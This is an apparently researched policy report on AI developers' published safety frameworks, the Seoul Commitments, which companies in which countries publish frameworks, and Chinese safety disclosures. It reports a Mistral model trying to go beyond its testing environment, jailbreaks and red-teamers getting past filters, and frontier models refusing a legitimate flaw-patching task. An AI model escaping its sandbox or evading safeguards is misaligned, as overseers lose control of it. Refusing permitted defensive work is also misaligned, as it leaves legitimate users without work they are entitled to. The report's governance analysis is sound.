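# Published safety frameworks of AI developers in different countries and their role in international coordination

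## What a safety framework is and what companies promised at Seoul

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Most frameworks come from frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train general-purpose models at or near the best current capability. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

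No company had published a safety framework before September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had, most of them American, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research non-profit that first proposed the idea. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces their influence on later laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks became an international matter in May 2024, when sixteen companies from six countries each promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one.

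### The parts of a framework

A developer usually starts from a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to a catastrophe. METR found three paths in most of the documents: a model helps someone build a biological weapon, automates cyberattacks, or speeds up AI development by doing AI research at expert level. For each path, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each risk. A model at "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development, whether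 or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filters against misuse, encryption and access limits that protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, or a later release. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, then inform the board. The last part, reporting, covers what the developer will disclose and to whom.

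All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine include capability thresholds (those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not), and eight contain conditions for halting development. Seven include a commitment to tests that draw out a model's full abilities, which matters because a less thorough test can make a dangerous model look safe.

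### One model, from test to release

Suppose a developer with rules much like OpenAI's trains a model called Heron. Both the model and its test results are fictional. The developer's threat model is a person with basic scientific training who uses a chatbot to make a known pathogen. A model crosses the developer's threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. Testing this directly would mean watching novices try to make pathogens, so the staff use a proxy test of 300 questions on troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. They decide beforehand that a score of 60 per cent will count as a warning.

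Heron scores 72. With a score of 40, the staff might have ruled out that it had crossed the threshold, but a high score is less conclusive. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, evaluations of this sort can help rule out a crossing but cannot establish one by themselves, so the company also looks to evidence that takes more effort to gather, such as probing by human experts. Heron's developer runs a trial in which forty novices plan laboratory work, half of them with the model's help. The helped half do somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Since the developer cannot rule out a crossing, it proceeds as if Heron had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI reports having done with real models in doubtful cases.

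The company then tests its safeguards by hiring outside testers to get dangerous answers past Heron's filter. They succeed in two days. The advisory group judges the residual risk too high and recommends against release, and the chief executive agrees. Engineers spend six weeks rebuilding the filter. A second team of testers fails to get past it in ten days, and the group now recommends release through the company's own website and programming interface. It advises against an open-weight release, in which anyone could download, run and alter Heron, because users could then remove the safeguards. The leadership accepts the advice, a board committee reviews the decision, and the company publishes the test results when it releases the model.

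Much in this story depends on the developer's own judgement. It chose 60 per cent as the alarm level and decided that ten days of failed attacks were enough. Another developer with the same written threshold could have released Heron six weeks earlier or not at all.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Because of this and a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed its work. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. By 1 September, further tests had persuaded OpenAI that Astra had reached the Critical level. It was the first model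 the company placed there, and releasing it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

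### Documents that resemble a framework

Developers also publish several kinds of documents that resemble safety frameworks but should not be counted as frameworks. The most common is the system card, a report on one model's tests and safeguards published around the time of its release. If the developer has a framework, the card records how the developer applied its rules to that model. OpenAI, for example, described the card for a set of its o-series models as the first under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. A company can also issue system cards without having a framework, in which case outsiders learn how a model scored but can't know what score would have stopped its release.

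Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and has committed to issuing one every three to six months, independently of model launches. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. In each one, Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A usage policy differs from these documents because it lists what customers may not do with a model, and doesn't cover what the developer will do if the model itself turns out to be dangerous.

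Government guidance causes the most confusion, partly because it too can be called a "framework". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which OpenAI names among the standards that inform its own approach, is advice from a public body to organisations in general. A country may have plenty of such guidance even if none of its developers has publicly stated what it would refuse to release. The assessment *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the term narrowly, to mean a company's own policy for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

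Even in that sense, some cases are hard to count. OpenAI has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework for its own approach and the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, so there are more documents than companies. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, separates IBM from the twelve companies that have published frameworks.

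### From Anthropic's first policy to Seoul

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to adopt it that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of required protections called an AI Safety Level. As GovAI explains, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy up to July 2026. Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to keep risk at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do.

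OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had a framework by the following May. Governments were meanwhile holding summits on the same risks. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The two hosts announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments for short, on the opening day. Thirteen more companies were in effect agreeing to publish safety frameworks, as three already had.

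### What the signatories promised

The full wording appears in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The second and fourth of its eight numbered paragraphs contain the main promises. In the second, each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to monitor how close its models come to them. In the fourth, it promises to set out processes under which it will further develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below them, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

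Each signatory was to show how it had done all this by publishing a safety framework in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A company that already had a framework could point to it. OpenAI (2025) cited its December 2023 framework in a progress report dated three days before the summit and said a revision would follow later in 2025.

The promise not to deploy is strong for a voluntary text, and Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed it on the day. He added, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that regulation would have to accompany it. The wording supports his point, because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has stayed below them. The text contains no penalty and names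 no body to hear complaints. Companies may change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons.

Two definitions further weaken the commitments. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Lacking capability thresholds therefore does not by itself put a framework in breach, but two signatories can set thresholds that nobody can compare. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, saw this problem at once and called for interoperable thresholds. The text also limits "frontier AI" to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory with less advanced models could argue that the commitments do not currently cover them, although it also promised to publish a framework.

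Companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. On a plain reading, the exception covers details, such as the test questions for a biological threat or the layout of a security system. It is hard to read as permission to publish no framework at all.

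### Who signed

The sixteen original signatories included one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. On 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, the UK government added four more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
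|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | Mistral AI | none |

Eleven of the twenty signatories are American and three are Chinese. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework. All twelve are signatories, so by that count eight signatories had not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which are among the best-known Chinese AI developers, had not signed. They were the only non-signatories in a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

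### What a foreign government or rival can see

The Seoul text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. If OpenAI keeps a detail out of its published documents, the text gives it a reason to tell the US government but not the Chinese government. The reverse is true for Zhipu. Information can also travel through other channels, such as intelligence services and private talks between companies, but signatories promised to show everyone only what they publish.

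Some restraint depends on what other developers do. An appendix to Anthropic's 2026 policy contains competitor-contingent commitments, which apply only if rivals meet a stated condition. One covers the most powerful class of models. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their level of protection and delay its own work until it can. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds, and it expects such promises to help only to the extent that other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" that they put safety first.

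OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, at some competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, the company gave the pause as an example of the safety choices it makes without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Published frameworks would only partly resolve that uncertainty, since a company can ignore its own framework, but they give outsiders a standard for judging the company's conduct. A developer that withholds a dangerous model and publishes nothing gives developers abroad no reason to do the same, because they can't distinguish its caution from an engineering delay.

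## Which developers publish a framework, country by country

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine are American, and the others are Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. The list includes no Chinese developers, and Mistral, the leading developer in Europe, is also absent. Evidence from 2026 shows that several of the twelve have rewritten their documents, but not that any company has joined or left the list. The total depends on what counts as a framework, and the share of the industry it represents depends on which companies one expects to have published one.

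### What counts as a published framework

The count includes only public documents that are in force and set out a developer's own policy on severe risks of the kind the Seoul Commitments address. It excludes government guidance, drafts and withdrawn documents. In March 2025, METR's list included eleven companies, but xAI's document was still a draft, so only ten had a framework in force. The total rose to twelve after xAI replaced its draft and Nvidia published a framework.

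IBM and Samsung, both Seoul signatories, come close to qualifying but do not. IBM has published a summary of its existing governance, which METR notes is not a framework for severe risks. Samsung has published an on-device AI Safety Framework, for AI that runs on the user's own phone or appliance, and METR lists it separately from the twelve. It does not cover large models running in data centres. Samsung could argue that it has nothing else to cover if it trains no model near the frontier. Accepting that argument would bring the count to thirteen publishers.

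The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, counts here as a non-publisher, although the records conflict. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but the entry names no document, and a framework that can't be identified doesn't count as public. Eight months later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the company "has no published framework" and urged it to publish one. METR also lists Zhipu among the signatories without one.

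METR's list is the natural starting point for a count, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found twelve frameworks to assess. The list is less reliable for identifying companies that have not published a framework, because METR names a company as missing only if it signed at Seoul. The list could also miss a policy published in Russian or Japanese by a company that never signed.

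### The twelve publishers

| Country | Developer | Document | Version and date | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | November 2026 |
| United States | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | August 2026 |
| United States | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | June 2026 |
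| United States | Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025, fuller document by June 2026 | June 2026 |
| United States | xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft by March 2025, updated by June 2026 | June 2026 |
| United States | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | March 2026 |
| United States | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | December 2025 |
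| United States | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | December 2025 |
| United States | Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Between March and December 2025 | December 2025 |
| South Korea | Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | December 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | December 2025 |
| Canada | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | December 2025 |

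Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google, which signed the Seoul commitments as an American company. Listing it under Britain would raise the number of countries to five, while the number of companies would stay the same.

The most recent evidence covers the companies with the most advanced models. METR's record of Anthropic's policy shows five versions between February and July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 but was still in use in August 2026, when the company applied it to its Astra model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Several of the other dates come from Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which preserves part of METR's list as of 20 March 2026. The Future of Life Institute later found, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,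 Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Google DeepMind may therefore have a version later than 3.0.

Some of the new documents came from companies that already had a framework, so they don't add to the number of companies with one. Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework in March 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May.

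A developer can also stop using its framework but leave it online. METR's running list recorded updates for only four of the twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Nothing shows that any of the others has lapsed, but an unrevised framework is weak evidence of current practice when companies replace their models every few months. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, promised in its policy to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. Outsiders cannot tell from the published policy whether Magic has developed them.

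### Naver, G42 and Cohere

The three publishers outside the United States wrote very different documents. METR checked each framework for nine elements, among them capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights, and conditions for halting development. G42's framework contains all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's contains five and Cohere's four. These counts only show which topics a framework covers, so one that mentions all nine can still commit its developer to little.

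G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has published a framework that covers biological threats and cyberattacks. One of its thresholds concerns a model that could enable someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon. Campos (2025) writes in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, the French risk-management organisation he founded, co-wrote the framework. A company with little experience in this area can evidently get much of the expertise from outside, so a lack of in-house specialists is a poor excuse for publishing nothing. The arrangement also shows that the ideas in a framework may come from outside the country where it is published.

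Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, has a framework that covers the broad risks of losing control over an AI system and of misuse, for example to make biochemical weapons. Naver says when it will evaluate its models and under what conditions it would hold back a deployment. It sets no capability thresholds, and METR found no provisions on protecting model weights from theft. A foreign government could learn from the framework which dangers Naver has considered, but would struggle to predict which test result would stop a release.

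Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, is a doubtful inclusion. The risks METR found in its framework are malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Malware can do damage on a large scale, but Cohere emphasises risks in particular fields of use over catastrophes. A strict reading of the severe-risk condition would exclude it, leaving eleven publishers in three countries. METR includes Cohere, and so does *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Keeping it makes the count comparable with theirs, but Canada is on the list only because of this one document.

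### Who kept the Seoul promise

All twelve publishers signed the Seoul Commitments, so the census also measures how many signatories did what they had promised.

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu AI (Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
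| Canada | 1 | 1 | none |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **8** |

The deadline of 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened, seems to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline, and Microsoft two days before it. By March, ten signatories had a framework in force. Only two more followed in the next nine months, and no source from 2026 lists another. Most companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks have not published a framework.

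The British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories only three days before the deadline, which partly excuses them for missing it. It does not explain why neither had published a framework by December 2025, when METR last recorded them as missing one, along with Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research body in Abu Dhabi. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence, Z.ai and Mistral still had not published one by June 2026. A framework issued since then by any of these six would raise the total, but later reporting on Mistral, which drew the most attention of the six in the second half of the year, mentions none.

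Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework as promised, compared with three of the nine others. Of the six signatories that are neither American nor Chinese, three published one. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each have one company that published a framework and one that did not, so the government's attitude cannot fully explain the outcome in either country.

### Mistral

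Mistral is a French company under the European Union's AI law, so it does not fit a contrast between open American companies and secretive Chinese ones. It signed the commitments at Seoul, and the deadline for publishing a framework fell at a summit in Paris, where it is based. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 as the best model from outside the United States and China.

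The Future of Life Institute assessed Mistral for the first time in July 2026, ranked it last of nine developers, three of them Chinese, and recommended that it publish a full safety framework. Mistral replied, according to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a report from the news agency AFP published by Boursorama, that the assessment suited closed models and penalised open-weight ones, because businesses that adopt an open-weight model decide how to calibrate and deploy it and can build the controls their own setting needs. It also said it complies with the EU's AI law. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, countered that his staff had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not answered their questionnaire.

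Mistral's defence partly excuses a low grade, because a developer that releases its weights can't monitor users or cut them off, and an assessment that rewards monitoring will favour companies that keep control. However, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, and they placed above Mistral. Nor does the defence explain why Mistral has no framework. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the release is the last decision it makes alone, and a framework exists to govern that decision. Meta published its first framework while it was releasing the weights of its Llama models.

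Mistral's release of Large 4 shows what outsiders miss. The company opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity specialists, vetted partners and state authorities were to attack and probe a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* reports that Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts. The weights were available for download by 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).

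Mistral arranged outside tests before an irreversible release, as a good framework would require, and one of its executives disclosed a worrying result. But neither step shows what result would have led Mistral to keep the weights private. This matters because, by Mistral's account, Large 4 scored 82 per cent on a test of reproducing and then patching real software flaws, the highest of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero on that test because they refused the task, and Mistral argues that such refusals hinder legitimate defenders. Large 4 stands out less on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which combines three tests. It scored 50, while the leaders, xAI's Grok 4.7 and a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 56. Even so, several American developers would have had to check a model at that level against their own thresholds.

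Mistral would have trouble arguing that Large 4 falls outside the Seoul text's narrow definition of frontier AI. The company described the model to Reuters as "closing the gap with frontier models", but its own announcement has a section headed "Frontier performance".

Mistral's leaders have also shown little sympathy for the concerns behind such documents. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, called the American debate over AI safety a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down. Mistral could hold that view and still publish a framework. Because it accuses its competitors of negligence and sells itself as the safer European alternative, it seems to have a good commercial reason to set out its own precautions.

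Mistral does publish other safety work. It released an open-weight model that screens text and images against whatever content policy the user supplies (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). It has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and may have told the regulator more than it has made public. On 9 November 2026 it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration for which President Emmanuel Macron had convened governments and companies. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, to build ways of shutting them down, and to strengthen internal oversight. Mistral could probably meet the first promise with system cards alone. Stanciuc's *AI firms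 sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

A country's political system seems to be a poor guide to whether its developers publish a framework. G42, based in a Gulf monarchy, has a framework that contains all nine of METR's elements and was written with French help, while Mistral, based in Paris, has no framework.

### Developers that never signed at Seoul

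The best-known developers outside the Seoul Commitments are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, though both disclose some safety work in other forms. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and the phone maker Xiaomi have also become leading developers. Neither was among the twelve developers METR listed in December 2025. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Xiaomi's best model at 46 on its general Intelligence Index, Moonshot's at 44 and Large 4 at 38.

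Stanciuc names ten companies as participants in the Paris Call, in which they made some public promise about safety. Of these, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have frameworks. The other six are Mistral, the American model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia, and none of them was on METR's list of publishers. That means little for Black Forest Labs, which specialises in generating images, or Synthesia, which specialises in video, because a threshold for help with biological weapons would fit their products badly. The absence of a framework is more relevant for Sakana and Domyn, which work on language models, although neither is among the leaders in capability.

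India's Sarvam AI, Israel's AI21 Labs and Russia's Sber and Yandex also train language models, but none was among the twelve. The evidence is thinnest for these companies because METR's list of missing companies covers only Seoul signatories. It supports the conclusion that no framework from these countries has attracted international notice. An unnoticed framework would do almost as little to reassure foreign governments as having none.

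### How the share changes with the denominator

Twelve publishers can represent a majority of the industry or a minority, depending on the group one compares them with.

| Group | Size | With a framework | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | 20 companies | 12 | 60% |
| Developers of leading models | 11 companies | 5 | 45% |
| Home countries of those eleven developers | 3 countries | 1 | 33% |

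The share of signatories that have published a framework is the right figure for judging whether companies kept their word. It is also fairly stable. Excluding Cohere lowers it to 55 per cent, while counting both Samsung's document and IBM's summary raises it to 70 per cent.

Five of the eleven leading AI developers have published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Mistral have not. The eleven are the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute assessed in July 2026, plus Moonshot and Xiaomi, whose models outscored Mistral's on the October index. This count indicates how much of the most capable AI falls under a public framework, but it leaves out seven of the world's twelve publishers, including Microsoft, Amazon and all three from outside the United States.

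This second share depends on the cut-off. It would be 100 per cent if only the leading American laboratories were counted. It would be zero for the open-weight models that Tom's Hardware compared with Large 4, since they come from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral. The zero should worry anyone who relies on frameworks to contain misuse, because developers cannot withdraw open-weight models after release.

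Countries are the natural unit for a treaty, but counting by country gives the least stable answer. The eleven leading developers come from the United States, China and France, and only the United States has a publisher, so the share is one country in three. An Associated Press report from the G7 summit of June 2026, carried by the cybersecurity news site SecurityWeek, described the United States and China as the world's only two major AI powers. If only those two are counted, the share is one in two. If the home countries of all the Seoul signatories are counted, it is four in six, or 67 per cent, because Naver, G42 and Cohere each add a country with a publisher. A negotiator who quoted the 67 per cent would be giving Cohere's document as much weight as all nine American ones together, and Canada as much weight as China, although China has five of the eleven leading developers and Canada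 has none.

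## What Chinese developers disclose

China's leading AI companies publish a lot about how their models work, and many let anyone download the weights, but they publish much less about safety. No leading Chinese company is known to have published a document stating which test results would stop a release. Several have signed pledges, reported some test results or explained a particular precaution.

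The evidence that no framework exists is strongest for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute found no framework at any of the three in July 2026. Its December 2025 index had found the same, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, although Z.ai had indicated by then that it was working on a plan for existential risk.

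The evidence on Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun is less direct. None of them was among the twelve companies that METR listed in December 2025 as having published frameworks. The best evidence for 2026 comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm that searched the release documents of all nine companies up to 15 September. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express, reports that SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This does not prove that the companies lack frameworks, since a company could have one and keep its test results private. But no framework from any of the nine had come to light by early December 2026.

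DeepSeek describes its precautions without making firm commitments. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) summarises a general document on DeepSeek's models and training, in which the company says that it evaluates safety, runs attack tests and develops internal systems for managing risk. DeepSeek does not disclose there how individual models scored or what it would do about a bad score.

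Some of DeepSeek's technical papers are more informative and include unfavorable results. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites one such result, that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) worked on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem. The project's staff then tried the company's website, where that system was presumably running, and did not find the results encouraging.

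### The industry commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments. Sixteen of the seventeen companies had not signed at Seoul. By elimination, the one that had was Zhipu AI, now Z.ai.

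Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thought the Seoul Commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text because the two were so similar, with some identical wording. He also reports that the Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he doubts that the companies' absence showed a lack of interest. China had done something similar in 2023, when it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration. Singer thinks an idea about governance lasts longer in China if officials can trace it to Chinese roots.

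| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming (simulated attacks and misuse) to find severe threats | Much the same |
| Transparency | Information on capabilities and limitations for the public and governments | Much the same |
| Organisation | Internal roles and accountability for safety | Internal structures for the security of frontier systems |
| Research and use | Research on risks, and use of models for global challenges | Much the same |
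| Data and infrastructure | Less extensive requirements | More comprehensive security requirements |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
| Thresholds | Each company defines the risks it would find intolerable | Nothing comparable |
| Response to a threshold | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below it | Nothing comparable |
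| Safety framework | Each company publishes one by February 2025 | No promise of a document with thresholds |

The two texts differ most in the last three rows, which contain the elements that make a safety framework more than a description of good practice. A company could keep all the Chinese commitments without deciding what would make a model too dangerous to release. Singer suggests the reason is political, because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have looked too restrictive. The Chinese text does cover open-source releases, which the Seoul text neglects and which matter more in China because so many developers there release their models' weights.

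State backing gives the voluntary Chinese commitments extra force. Working groups of the same alliance helped create an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and the groups' recommendations became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Signatories therefore have reason to expect that officials may later require what the companies promised. But the commitments do not include thresholds, so this pressure does not push companies to set them.

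Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul Commitments in time for the Paris summit and then publish frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI did join, but neither is known to have published one. In July 2025 the industry alliance restated its own commitments, the industry's main promise on safety, but DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, was no longer among the signatories. Official interest in severe risks was growing, however. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* describes the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, held in Shanghai that month, at which the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

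### The Shanghai framework and its thresholds

The closest Chinese equivalent to a safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published it in July 2025. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and models that deceive their operators or copy themselves.

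Each risk has two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that the framework defines as intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can deploy it routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment. Past the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. To decide which zone a model belongs in, the developer considers its test score, where people will use it and who might cause harm with it.

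The laboratory then assessed about twenty Chinese and Western models. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The newsletter Import AI noted that the findings closely matched those of Western laboratories.

The Shanghai document contains guidelines for developers in general, but no commitments about how the laboratory will handle any particular model of its own. Because the laboratory is itself a developer, the document could in principle make it China's first publisher of a safety framework. METR did not include the document among the twelve frameworks it counted five months later, and no leading Chinese company is known to have adopted its thresholds. Counting it would add a country to the total but would not bring any of the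 eleven leading developers under a framework.

Concordia AI, which continues to test companies' models from outside, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The developers of those models had not said beforehand what they would do if a model crossed it.

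### Two counts of published test results

SemiAnalysis counted how often Chinese developers publish safety results for individual models. Its researchers collected 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Arab 48 reports that 741 of these were for products and 116 were research models. For each model, the researchers recorded its release date, its licence and whether people could download the weights. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

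A result had to concern a named model and contain a number or a substantive finding. It could be about harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had evaluated the model did not count, and a flagship model's result did not count for its smaller versions.

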